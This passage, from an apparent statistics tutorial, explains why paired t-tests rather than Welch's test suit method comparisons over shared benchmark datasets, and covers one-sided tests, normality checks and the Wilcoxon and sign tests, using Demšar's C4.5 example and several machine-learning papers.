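Dividing *d̄* by *s* without the √*N* gives a standardised gain, often called Cohen's *d*, which is 0.76 here. It does not grow with the number of datasets, so researchers use it as a measure of effect size. In their pooled test of 27 pairs, Liu and colleagues got a *t* of 1.858, and dividing by √27 gives the 0.36 that they call a moderate effect. However, because the gain is divided by its own variability, the result reflects how consistent the gain is rather than how large. A method that gained between 0.0009 and 0.0011 on every dataset would have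 a very large standardised gain but no practical value.

### Welch's test on the same scores

Welch's test uses the mean and standard deviation of each column. The C4.5 scores average 0.805 with a standard deviation of 0.160, and the C4.5+m scores average 0.820 with a standard deviation of 0.159. Squaring the standard deviations and dividing by 14 gives 0.00183 and 0.00180, which add up to 0.00363. The standard error is the square root of that sum, 0.060, and *t* is the difference in means divided by the standard error, 0.0155/0.060, or 0.26. Because the two columns have almost equal variances, ν is 26.0.

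| | Paired | Welch |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.0155 | 0.0155 |
| Standard error | 0.00545 | 0.060 |
| *t* | 2.85 | 0.26 |
| Degrees of freedom | 13 | 26.0 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.007 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.004 to 0.027 | −0.108 to 0.139 |
| Smallest significant gain (one-sided, 0.05 level) | 0.010 | 0.103 |

With these standard errors, an average gain has to be about ten times larger to reach significance in Welch's test, which is hard to achieve when the baseline already averages 0.805 and the maximum is 1. A hypothetical method that halves C4.5's error on every dataset would raise 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.95, an improvement few published methods match. The paired test gives this method a *t* of 4.56 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005. Welch's test gives a *t* of 2.04 and a p-value of 0.056, just short of significance. If the method instead removes a third of the error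 on every dataset, the paired *t* is still 4.56, but Welch's falls to 1.26.

The choice of test also changes the standardised gain. Dividing the average gain by the standard deviation of the differences gives 0.76, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores (about 0.159) gives 0.10. By the usual labels, the first is a medium effect, close to large, and the second is negligible. A paper that reports Cohen's *d* for a comparison over datasets therefore needs to state which standard deviation it used.

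### Where the variance goes

The reason for the gap is the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(*d*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), measures how far the two columns rise and fall together. To calculate it, we multiply each dataset's deviation from the average of *A* by its deviation from the average of *B*, add up the products and divide by *N* − 1. On the fourteen datasets the formula becomes

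0.000415 = 0.025660 + 0.025149 − 2 × 0.025197

Welch's test uses the first two terms on the right but omits the third, the covariance term, which cancels nearly all of their sum. The correlation *r*, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, is 0.992. Pairing therefore removes over 99% of the variance and makes the standard error 11 times smaller.

The correlation is so high because the datasets differ far more than the methods do. Any sensible classifier scores 1.000 or close to it on mushroom and poorly on lung cancer. We can write each score as a sum:

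*A*ᵢ = μ + *b*ᵢ + (the baseline's own variation on dataset *i*)

*B*ᵢ = μ + δ + *b*ᵢ + (the new method's own variation on dataset *i*)

where *b*ᵢ is how easy dataset *i* is for both methods and δ is the true average gain. Subtracting one line from the other removes μ and *b*ᵢ, so the paired test never has to deal with the range of difficulty from lung cancer to mushroom. In Welch's test that range, which has nothing to do with which method is better, makes up almost the whole of the standard error.

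Demšar also points out that the paired test and the test for unrelated samples share a numerator, and that pairing reduces the standard error by the variance between the datasets. The effect is well known in other fields. *A framework to assess the impact of number of trials*, which is about measuring muscle responses to brain stimulation, writes the paired *t* with the covariance under the square root and notes that setting it to zero gives the unpaired *t*. *A robust tool for discriminative analysis and feature selection in paired samples* compares gene activity in a tumour and in the healthy tissue around it. Two samples from one patient resemble each other, as two scores on one dataset do, so pairing can change the significance greatly even though the average difference stays the same.

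Welch's test ignores which scores come from the same dataset. If we shuffle the C4.5+m column, so that mushroom's 1.000 ends up next to C4.5's score on lung cancer, the averages and standard deviations don't change, and neither does Welch's *t*. The variance of the differences, averaged over every possible shuffle, is exactly Var(*A*) + Var(*B*). Proschan (2004), in *A Permutation Approach to the Behrens-Fisher Problem*, builds a test on this idea for two samples with no natural pairing. It averages over all possible pairings, and for samples of equal size it amounts to using the unpaired *t* with half the usual degrees of freedom. This makes sense when every pairing is as good as any other, but in a results table the two scores on the same dataset belong together.

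Proschan observes that a paired test is valid whether or not the two variances are equal, which removes the usual reason for preferring Welch's test. If C4.5+m's scores varied much less across datasets than C4.5's, the paired test would still be valid, because it relies only on the variance of the differences.

### Welch's statistic when there is no gain

When the two columns have the same variance σ², the variance of the differences is 2(1 − *r*)σ², a form that *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* uses for clinical trials. Welch's test uses 2σ² instead, so with equal numbers of scores its *t* is the paired *t* multiplied by √(1 − *r*). For the fourteen datasets the multiplier is 0.09, and 0.09 × 2.85 gives the 0.26 we found above.

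If the two methods are equally good on average, the paired *t* varies around zero with a variance of about 1 (slightly more with few datasets). Welch's *t* therefore has a variance of about 1 − *r*, which here is about 0.01, and a standard deviation of about 0.1. To be significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test, it must exceed 1.71, which is 17 standard deviations above zero. For normally distributed scores, that would happen less than once in a billion comparisons, although the test is supposed to give a false alarm in one out of twenty.

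Welch's test almost never gives a false alarm here, but it misses real gains just as reliably. If the true average gain were exactly the observed 0.0155, Welch's *t* would vary around 0.26 instead of 0, with the same narrow spread, and would still almost never reach 1.71. So a large p-value from Welch's test on a table like this is no evidence that the methods are equally good, because it would have been large either way.

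### The same comparison on fourteen retrieval datasets

Modern methods behave the same way. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, compared ways of scoring how well a query matches a document. An embedding model turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions, while the dot product also takes their lengths into account. Feng and Watanabe trained an existing retrieval model, Contriever, with each scoring rule on about 82,000 questions, then tested it on the fourteen datasets of BEIR, a suite of search tasks from other domains. The scores range from 0 to 100, measure how well the system orders its top ten results, and are averaged over three training runs.

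| Dataset | Cosine | Dot product | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 49.70 | 44.96 | −4.74 |
| Climate-FEVER | 20.05 | 19.12 | −0.93 |
| CQADupStack | 29.99 | 34.57 | +4.58 |
| DBPedia | 35.08 | 39.16 | +4.08 |
| FEVER | 67.10 | 73.62 | +6.52 |
| FiQA | 27.05 | 29.98 | +2.93 |
| HotpotQA | 52.90 | 63.17 | +10.27 |
| NFCorpus | 31.45 | 33.24 | +1.79 |
| NQ | 34.55 | 36.37 | +1.82 |
| Quora | 84.45 | 86.15 | +1.70 |
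| SCIDOCS | 15.63 | 16.35 | +0.72 |
| SciFact | 61.42 | 68.40 | +6.98 |
| TREC-COVID | 46.10 | 47.27 | +1.17 |
| Touché-2020 | 18.00 | 16.36 | −1.64 |
| **Average** | **41.0** | **43.5** | **+2.5** |
| **Standard deviation** | **20.2** | **21.9** | **3.8** |

A reader can run Welch's test with only the averages and standard deviations of the two score columns. The standard error is √(20.2²/14 + 21.9²/14), or 7.96, so *t* is about 0.31 and the one-sided p-value about 0.38. To be significant by this test, the dot product would have needed to gain more than 13 points on a baseline of 41.

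Feng and Watanabe ran a paired t-test with the datasets as observations and marked the gain as significant at the 0.05 level. Their scores support this, since the differences have a standard error of 1.03, which gives a *t* of 2.45 and a two-sided p-value of 0.029. The two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.987, almost as high as in Demšar's example, although the tasks, models and measure are all different.

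The paper has three further scoring rules. One ignores the length of the query vector, another ignores the length of the document vector, and a third learns how much of each length to use. The table compares all four rules with cosine similarity on the BEIR datasets.

| Scoring rule | Average gain | Standard deviation of *d* | Paired *t* | Two-sided p-value | Welch's *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
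| Dot product | 2.52 | 3.84 | 2.45 | 0.029 | 0.32 |
| Ignores query length | 3.05 | 4.02 | 2.83 | 0.014 | 0.39 |
| Ignores document length | 1.49 | 4.08 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Learned | 2.62 | 3.06 | 3.20 | 0.007 | 0.33 |

The learned rule has a smaller average gain than the rule that ignores query length, but a higher paired *t*, because its gains vary less across datasets. Welch's test barely distinguishes the four rules, since each *t* is roughly the average gain divided by 8. The paired results match the significance marks in Feng and Watanabe's table. However, their main text reports p < 0.01 on BEIR for all of these methods, while for Contriever only the learned rule reaches that level.

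The same paper reports two different standard deviations for each average, so it is easy to put the wrong one in the formula. One table gives the averages as 41.0 ± 20.2 and 43.5 ± 21.9, and another gives them as 41.0 ± 0.5 and 43.5 ± 0.1. The large figures are standard deviations over the fourteen datasets, and the small ones are over three training runs. Using the small ones, with *n* = 3, gives Welch's *t* of about 8, but this tests only whether retraining would change the order of the two methods on these fourteen datasets.

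On smaller suites, the paired *t* depends heavily on the spread of a few numbers. On three test sets from the same source as the training data, the learned rule gained 1.31, 1.11 and 1.23 points. These gains are so close together that *t* is 21, and the two-sided p-value is 0.002 even with two degrees of freedom. On four datasets whose questions require combining several documents, the dot product had a larger average gain of 6.8 points, but its gains ranged from 2.2 to 10.3, so *t* is only 3.4 and the p-value 0.04. With three datasets, a very small standard deviation may be due to chance, and the test's output would not show this.

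### When the scores correlate weakly or negatively

The correlation between the two methods' scores determines how wrong Welch's test is. The table shows approximately how often a two-sided Welch's test at the 0.05 level would declare a difference between two equally good methods on fourteen datasets, assuming normal scores with equal variances.

| Correlation between columns | Var(*d*) relative to Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) | False alarms from Welch's test |
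|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | practically none |

The paired test has a false-alarm rate of 5% in every row, because it measures the variance of the differences directly, whatever the correlation.

At a correlation of zero, both tests are valid and Welch's has a small advantage. It has 26 degrees of freedom instead of 13, so its cut-off is 2.06 instead of 2.16 and its confidence intervals are about 5% narrower. A researcher who pairs scores that turn out to be unrelated loses only that much precision. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* gives a threshold of 0.5 for a different choice, whether to analyse each patient's final measurement in a clinical trial or the change since the start. The change varies less only if the two measurements correlate above 0.5. Over datasets,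 both the paired and unpaired tests subtract one method's average from the other's, so pairing helps as soon as the correlation is appreciably above zero.

Correlations near zero are unusual over a varied suite, even when one method fails badly. Feng and Watanabe also trained a model called E5, whose last step sets every vector to the same length. They had to remove that step to test the dot product, and the model largely broke down. Its score fell from 50 to 1 on ArguAna and from 20 to 0 on Touché-2020. Even so, its fourteen scores correlate at 0.75 with those of the intact version. The average loss of 19.6 points is significant in both tests, with a *t* of −5.0 in the paired test and −2.5 in Welch's.

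Weaker correlations are common when the observations are test items instead of datasets. In *PRISM*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared language models that rank financial documents, using about 200 queries for each of two tasks. They published 95% intervals for each system's average and paired intervals for some of the differences, from which we can calculate the correlation. The best system scored 0.837 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a GPT-5 system scored 0.784, with intervals of about ±0.018 and ±0.020. If the two averages varied independently, the interval for the difference would be ±0.027. The paired interval is ±0.020, which implies a correlation of about 0.46. The same calculation for another system gives about 0.28. Pairing is still worthwhile here, but it narrows the intervals by a quarter or less, whereas on the fourteen datasets it makes them about ten times narrower.

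A negative correlation makes Welch's test too lenient, because the true variance of the differences is then larger than the one it uses. Two methods with opposite strengths could produce such a correlation, but a more likely cause is normalising by the best and worst scores in the table. With only two methods, one then scores 1 and the other 0 on every dataset without a tie, so the correlation is exactly −1. Leaving out two ties, C4.5+m wins on ten of Demšar's datasets and loses on two. On these zeros and ones, Welch's *t* is 4.20 (two-sided p = 0.0004), while the paired *t* is 2.97 (p = 0.013). Ranks from a comparison of two methods have the same defect, because when one method is first the other must be second.

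## When Welch's test is the right choice, and when a one-sided test is allowed

Welch's test is the right choice when the two methods' scores are not paired, as is often the case for training runs on a single dataset or scores on two different sets of datasets. It is wrong for two methods scored on the same suite, because each dataset pairs their scores. Sometimes the scores are paired but a paper reports only means and standard deviations, so a reader can run Welch's test but not the paired test.

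### Separately seeded runs on one dataset

Suppose we train two methods 25 times each on the same dataset, with a new random seed every time. Run 7 of one method has no more in common with run 7 of the other than with run 8, so we have no basis for pairing them. Each training run is one observation, and the result applies only to that dataset.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed why one run per method is not enough. They trained the same neural network design 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in news text, changing only the random seed. They divided the trained models at random into two groups and compared the groups as if they were competing methods. Since both groups used the same method, every significant difference was a false alarm.

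| What they compared | Test | False alarms at the 0.05 level, across the seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One run from each group | Bootstrap | 10.7% to 34.5% |
| The best of 50 runs from each group, chosen on separate development data | Bootstrap | 9.4% to 29.1% |
| 25 runs from each group | Welch | 4.6% to 5.2% |

The bootstrap test, which resamples the test items, correctly tests whether one trained model is better than another, but two models from the same method can really differ. On a task of detecting events in text, a gap of about 2 points was enough for significance, but 5% of pairs of runs from the same method differed by more than 4.3 points. Averaging over runs reduced these differences slowly. With five-run averages, 5% of pairs still differed by more than 1.9 points, and with twenty-run averages, by more than about 1 point.

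Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) used Welch's test in this way in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They compared four training objectives (the formulas a network minimises as it learns) by how well the trained network recognised images unlike its training data. They trained a network five times with each objective on each of three image datasets, ranked the objectives by average score, and tested each one against the next one down. The table shows the scores (AUROC, in per cent) for CIFAR-10, one of the three datasets, on unfamiliar images that resemble the training images. The last two columns come from applying Welch's formula to the published averages and standard deviations.

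| Objective | Average of five runs | Standard deviation | Welch's *t* against the next row | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 88.85 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Average precision | 88.80 | 0.19 | 2.77 | 0.035 |
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 | 0.42 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| Prototype | 87.87 | 0.37 | | |

The runs are independent, so Welch's test is valid, but it accounts only for the variation between runs on CIFAR-10. The triplet objective came first there but last on both other datasets, 9.1 points behind the leader on ImageNet-200. More runs on CIFAR-10 would not have revealed this. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default across datasets, but none of their Welch tests assesses that claim.

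Separate seeds do not always make runs independent. If each run also draws a new train/test split, and both methods use the same splits, the scores are still paired. An easy test set then raises both methods' scores, and a paired test on the differences removes that effect.

### Why Welch's test and not Student's

Genç and colleagues chose Welch's test over Student's two-sample test because scores may vary more between runs for some objectives than for others. Student's test assumes the two samples have equal variance and pools them to estimate it. The larger sample has more influence on this estimate, so the test can produce too many false positives when the smaller sample is noisier.

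For example, suppose a researcher has 5 runs of a new method and 20 runs of a baseline, with standard deviations of 3 points and 1 point. The true standard error of the difference is √(9/5 + 1/20), or 1.36 points. Student's test pools the two variances and estimates the standard error as about 0.77, so at the 0.05 level it declares a difference between equally good methods about a quarter of the time. If the standard deviations are swapped, the pooled estimate is too large and the test almost never declares a difference. Welch's test estimates each variance separately and keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% in both cases.

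When both methods have the same number of runs, Student's and Welch's tests differ only in their degrees of freedom, which matters more with five runs than with hundreds. For average precision against cross-entropy in the table above, the p-value is 0.024 with Student's test (8 degrees of freedom) and 0.035 with Welch's (5.6 degrees of freedom). The difference is small, and Welch's test is the safer default for independent samples.

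Welch's correction doesn't help with paired scores, because Welch's test and Student's unpaired t-test both leave out the covariance between the two methods' scores. The paired t-test doesn't require equal variances.

### Working from published summaries

Reimers and Gurevych point out that Welch's test needs only the average, the variance and the number of runs for each method. A researcher can therefore compare new runs with published ones, or test somebody else's claim, without the other team's raw scores. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* used the test to check a 2023 study of differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on a model and adds noise to protect the people in the data. The noise can reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. Welch's test on the study's table of results showed that private training without further tuning had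 significantly widened the gap in AUC between groups on only two of the five datasets.

To compute *t* from published averages, a reader needs to know how many runs each average covers and what the number after the ± sign means. If it is a standard error over ten runs and the reader takes it for a standard deviation, *t* will be √10, or about 3.2, times too large.

Summaries over datasets are harder to use. Even if two methods ran on the same suite, a reader can't tell from their averages and standard deviations how strongly their scores are correlated. But because Welch's *t* and the paired *t* differ by a factor of √(1 − *r*), we can work out how high the correlation *r* would have to be for a significant paired result. In Demšar's example, Welch's *t* was 0.26, so a one-sided paired test is significant at the 0.05 level if *r* is above about 0.98. The actual value was 0.992, but a reader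 with only the summaries could not have known that. If the papers print per-dataset scores for the same versions of the datasets, copying them into one table is far better.

### Methods scored on different datasets

If one team scores its method on fourteen datasets and another team uses fourteen different ones, the scores can't be paired, so Welch's test is the right choice. But it will rarely detect a difference, because datasets vary so much in difficulty. With scores as spread out as those in Demšar's table, a one-sided Welch's test would need about 1,300 datasets per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.0155, while the paired test would need about a dozen.

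The test also assumes that the datasets in both suites come from the same source. If one team chose easier datasets, a significant difference may reflect that choice. When the suites overlap, a paired test on the shared datasets avoids this and can be more sensitive, even if there are only a few.

### A Welch test over fourteen categories

In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored ten language models on 3,661 multiple-choice medical questions. They sorted the questions into fourteen categories, such as diagnosis and referral decisions, and took a weighted average of the category accuracies. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 82.74 and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 78.13. They reported a p-value of 0.0043 for the difference, using Welch's test.

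They write that the fourteen accuracies "were assumed to be independent". That assumption fails because a question can belong to several categories. For example, one question about anaemia in a patient with arthritis counts towards diagnosis, complications and adverse drug reactions. The two models' scores are not independent either, because both models answered the same questions.

The published p-value is calculated from the two averages and their ± figures, not from a test on the fourteen accuracies. Li and colleagues give the averages as 82.74 ± 1.20 and 78.13 ± 1.28. Dividing the gap of 4.61 points by √(1.20² + 1.28²) gives 2.63, and a normal curve has 0.0043 of its area above 2.63. The ± figures must therefore be standard errors based on the number of questions. The accuracies vary much more across categories, with standard deviations of 7.0 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for Qwen.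 The table compares the published calculation with two tests on the fourteen accuracies, both of which weight the categories equally.

| Calculation | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures, with a normal curve | 2.63 | | 0.0043 |
| Welch's test on the fourteen category accuracies | 2.24 | 19.1 | 0.019 |
| Paired test on the fourteen category differences | 3.99 | 13 | 0.0008 |

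DeepSeek-R1 leads in thirteen categories by 2.9 to 8.6 points and trails by 9.5 points in referral decisions. Pairing the scores by category strengthens the evidence because both models score lower in roughly the same categories, but the p-value of 0.0008 is probably too small because the categories share questions. McNemar's test, with each question counted once, is a better choice. It would support a claim about questions like these, but not about other medical skills.

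Li and colleagues found that scores on 70 written clinical cases were not normally distributed and switched to the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. Like Welch's test, it treats the scores as two separate samples. Demšar recommended a different Wilcoxon test, the signed-rank test, which uses the paired differences. Pairing helps most when cases differ widely, and Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen such cases. DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini-1.5-pro by 81.80 to 76.46, with a p-value of 0.046. If the two models' scores correlated at 0.5 across cases, pairing would have cut the standard error by about 30%.

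*SELU* (Peña and Herbold, 2025) compared language models on 22 software-engineering tasks with a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test, which uses the difference in performance between two models on each task.

### Welch tests over five folds

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* uses a Welch test to compare ordinary and private training. For each kind of training, it trains a model on each of the five training sets of a cross-validation and scores all five models on one held-out test set. The Welch test treats all ten scores as independent.

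The five scores for one method are not independent, because any two of the training sets share three quarters of their examples. Dietterich, and later Nadeau and Bengio, identified this problem in resampled data, and pairing does not solve it.

Models trained on the same fold do form pairs across the two methods. A paired test would use five differences, one for each fold, so it would have 4 degrees of freedom instead of up to 8, and a two-sided cut-off of 2.78 instead of 2.31. Pairing therefore helps only if the correlation between the two columns is above about 0.3. The correlation may not be that high here, because all the models share one test set and only the training folds could make the scores rise and fall together. Welch's test therefore does less harm here than when it is used across datasets.

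None of these objections would change the conclusions about the larger gaps in the study. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, private training cut accuracy from 85.56% to 84.91%, and Welch's *t* is about 10. The choice of test and the study's use of one-sided tests matter for the marginal results.

### What a one-sided test assumes

A two-sided test has the null hypothesis that the true average gain δ is zero, and both large gains and large losses count against it. A one-sided test has the null hypothesis that δ is zero or negative, so only gains count against it. Both tests use the same statistic, but the one-sided p-value uses only one tail of the t-distribution. It is half the two-sided p-value if the new method is ahead, and one minus that half if it is behind.

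Switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test lowers the cut-off for the paired t-test on fourteen datasets from 2.16 to 1.77 at the 0.05 level. Demšar's example is significant either way, but some published results are significant only in a one-sided test. For example, Liu and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.037 for their routing-free language models, which would be 0.074 in a two-sided test.

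The halved p-value is valid only if the researcher fixed the direction before seeing the results. Someone who tests in whichever direction the results point gets a false alarm 10% of the time, 5% in each tail. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* explicitly uses this procedure, declaring one model worse or better if the one-sided p-value is below 0.05 in the direction *t* points. This is a two-sided test at the 0.10 level. The paper applies it to every combination of training settings tried, 128 of them for ordinary training on the smaller tabular datasets. Even if the test were otherwise exact and private training made no difference, about 13 of those 128 comparisons would come out as better or worse.

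### When the new method does worse

*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of one. The user chooses how often the set must contain the right label, for example 90% of the time, and smaller sets are then more useful. The paper adjusts four existing methods with a measure of how unfamiliar each image is to the model. For three of the four, it uses one-sided Welch tests to check whether the adjusted sets were smaller on average. Of the 60 tests, 36 used classifiers trained on balanced data and 24 used classifiers trained on data where some classes were much rarer than others. In total, 53 of the 60 tests were significant.

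One of the other seven has a p-value of 1.000. For the APS method on ImageNet at the 90% level, the average set size over ten trials is 1.60 without the adjustment and 1.66 with it, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. Welch's *t* is 5.3 in the wrong direction, and a two-sided test would give a p-value below 0.001. This is strong evidence that the adjustment made the sets larger, but in a column of one-sided p-values it is hard to tell from the other non-significant results.

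The 1.66 may be a misprint, because another table in the same paper gives 1.605 and 1.599 for the same setting, a tiny improvement with a one-sided p-value of about 0.27. Akhavan Attar and colleagues probably calculated the p-values from the rounded table, because two of the other p-values are exactly 0.500, which is what the formula gives when two rounded averages are equal. A two-sided test would have marked the 1.66 as a significant loss and prompted somebody to check it.

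A reader can convert a one-sided p-value to a two-sided one by doubling it or, if it is above 0.5, by subtracting it from 1 and doubling the result, but only if the paper prints the number. If the paper prints only "not significant", the reader can't tell whether the method had no effect or clearly lost.

The matching confidence interval is also one-sided. For Demšar's fourteen datasets, it runs from a gain of 0.006 upwards without limit, while the two-sided interval runs from 0.004 to 0.027. The one-sided interval has a slightly higher lower end but doesn't show how large the gain could be.

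### Testing one's own method

People who propose a method usually want to show that it is better than the baseline, and a one-sided test fits that aim. If the decision is whether to replace the baseline, the baseline stays whether the new method is equally good or worse. The one-sided test also needs about 21% fewer datasets than the two-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting a given gain at the 0.05 level, which helps when each dataset requires new training runs.

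The case for a one-sided test is strongest when the research question fixes the direction. The study that compared language models with random guessing on 24 tabular datasets is an example, because nobody would conclude anything useful from a model that did worse than guessing.

The case for a one-sided test is weaker when a new method is compared with a good baseline. Researchers nearly always expect their own method to win, so they can justify a one-sided test in almost every paper, which in effect raises the two-sided significance level from 0.05 to 0.10. Readers rarely have a record showing that the researchers chose the test in advance, and the temptation to switch is greatest when the two-sided p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10. Readers who already use the baseline, or are choosing among several methods, also want to know whether the new one is worse.

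One compromise is a one-sided test at the 0.025 level, which is customary in clinical trials. It requires the same evidence for a gain as a two-sided test at 0.05, so researchers get no advantage from choosing it after they see the results. Another is to report the two-sided p-value and interval, along with the direction the researchers predicted. Readers who accept the prediction can then halve the p-value.

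## Checking normality, and the rank and resampling tests used in its place

The paired t-test on Demšar's fourteen datasets gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007. It is exact only if the differences are independent draws from a normal distribution, and real differences never quite are. AUCs cannot exceed 1, for example, so the differences between them are bounded, while a normal distribution has no bounds. We therefore need to know how far off the p-value could be and whether another test would do better.

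### What has to be close to normal

The paired t-test allows scores of any shape, and in practice the differences don't have to be normal either. Urbano (2026) explains in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* that the p-value depends on the data only through *t*, so the test works well if the average difference is close to normal. He reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that five applied the normality assumption to the scores, six left it unclear and only two applied it to the average. Researchers also mistakenly apply it to the scores. Li and colleagues, for example, switched to a rank test because their scores on 70 clinical cases were not normal, which is not in itself a reason to avoid a t-test.

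According to the **central limit theorem**, the average of many independent draws from any distribution with finite variance is close to normal. How many draws this takes depends mainly on the distribution's **skewness**, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few large gains stretch the distribution to the right. Averaging *N* differences divides the skewness by √*N*. Demšar's fourteen differences have a skewness of 1.06, mostly because of lymphography and rheum, so the skewness of their average is about 0.28.

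With 5 to 30 datasets, outliers and skewness affect the t-test differently. Outliers on both sides inflate the standard error, so the test misses real gains but rarely gives false alarms. When Urbano simulated samples of five from a symmetric, heavy-tailed distribution, the test gave false alarms 3.2% of the time instead of 5%.

Skewness can cause false alarms in the t-test. Suppose a new method gains about one point on 90% of datasets and loses about nine points on the other 10%, so its true average gain is zero. A suite of ten datasets has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing none of the datasets with losses. All ten differences are then close to +1, so their standard deviation is tiny and *t* is huge. The t-test's false-alarm rate is therefore about 35% with ten datasets, falling to about 12% with 50 and 7% with 100.

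Here the skewness is negative, and nearly all the false alarms favour the new method. When the skewness is positive, with many small changes and a few large gains, the false alarms favour the baseline. Demšar's differences look more like the positive case, so their one-sided p-value of 0.007 is probably too large.

### Why normality tests don't settle the question

Researchers often test the differences for normality first and use the t-test only if the differences pass. Demšar points out that normality tests such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov are unlikely to detect a departure from normality with fewer than about 30 datasets, the only case in which the t-test needs normal differences.

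For example, the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how closely the sorted values follow the pattern of a normal sample, gives a statistic of 0.894 for his fourteen differences. The p-value is just under 0.10, so they pass at the 0.05 level. But a sample from a clearly skewed distribution would also pass if it happened to look close to normal. In the example with the hidden 10% of bad datasets, a normality test can't help in the suites where the t-test goes wrong, because those suites contain no bad datasets.

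On a large suite, the opposite happens. With several hundred datasets, a normality test will detect small departures that no longer affect the average.

Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, discuss the same problem for optimisation algorithms, which are compared on problem instances instead of datasets. They note that most analysts are satisfied with a normal Q-Q plot, which plots the sorted differences against the values expected from a normal sample and is roughly straight if the differences are normal. If the differences don't look normal, they suggest resampling them to estimate the distribution of the average and checking whether that is normal. This is closer to what the t-test needs, but the resampled averages come from the same few differences, so they can't show how the methods differ on kinds of dataset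 that the suite lacks.

For a small suite, a plot of the differences and some knowledge of the method are more useful than a normality test. A researcher who knows that a method can fail badly on some kinds of data has reason to expect the differences to be negatively skewed, even if no such failure has appeared yet.

### Wilcoxon's signed-rank test

Wilcoxon's test replaces the size of each difference with its rank. We sort the differences by absolute size, give the smallest rank 1 and the largest rank *N*, and give tied differences the average of their ranks. We then add up the ranks of the gains and the losses separately.

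| Dataset | *d* | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Adult (sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 |
| Voting | +0.009 | 8 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 |
| Wine | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 |
| Cmc | +0.033 | 12 |
| Rheum | +0.047 | 13 |
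| Lymphography | +0.063 | 14 |

The ranks of the gains add up to 91.5 and those of the losses to 10.5. Demšar splits the ranks of the two zeros evenly between the sums, which gives 93 and 12. For fourteen datasets, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level (two-sided) if the smaller sum is 21 or less, and 12 is well below that.

If the methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric around zero, each rank is equally likely to belong to a gain or a loss. There are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to assign signs to the fourteen ranks, and in 70 of them the ranks of the losses sum to 12 or less. The one-sided p-value is therefore 70/16,384, or 0.0043, and the two-sided p-value is 0.0085.

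Wilcoxon dropped the zero differences, and most software still does. That leaves twelve differences with rank sums of 71.5 and 6.5, and an exact two-sided p-value of 0.0073. Many programs switch to a normal approximation when there are zeros or ties, which gives about 0.012. All three results are significant, but two papers reporting "a Wilcoxon test" on the same table can publish different p-values. Demšar also advises against rounding the differences to one or two decimals, because this creates more ties and reduces the test's power.

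An outlier affects Wilcoxon's test less than it affects the t-test. If the gain on lymphography doubled, the t-test's result would weaken, but the gain would still have rank 14 and Wilcoxon's p-value would not change. But when the differences are normal, Wilcoxon's test needs about 5% more observations than the t-test to reach the same power in large samples.

### The sign test

The sign test uses only the number of wins. C4.5+m won on ten datasets, lost on two and tied on two. Demšar splits the ties evenly between the methods, because a tie is evidence that they are equally good, and this gives C4.5+m 11 wins. The critical value in his table for 14 datasets is 11 wins at the 0.05 level, so he calls the result significant.

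Under an exact calculation, 11 wins out of fourteen falls just short of significance. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of fourteen wins and losses, 470 contain at least 11 wins, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.029 and a two-sided p-value of 0.057. Demšar's table matches a normal approximation, in which the number of wins must reach *N*/2 + 1.96 × √*N*/2. For fourteen datasets this is 10.7, which rounds up to 11, but the exact test requires 12. The table is also too lenient for 5, 8 and 11 datasets. For example, it lists five wins out of five as significant, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

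If we drop the ties instead, C4.5+m has ten wins out of twelve and the two-sided p-value is 0.039. Whether the difference is significant under the sign test therefore depends on how we treat the two tied datasets.

The sign test makes the fewest assumptions. It doesn't require a common scale, so it works even if a point of AUC means something different on every dataset. But it has low power, and Demšar concluded that it was too weak to be generally useful, since one method has to win on almost every dataset for the difference to be significant.

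### The sign-flip permutation test

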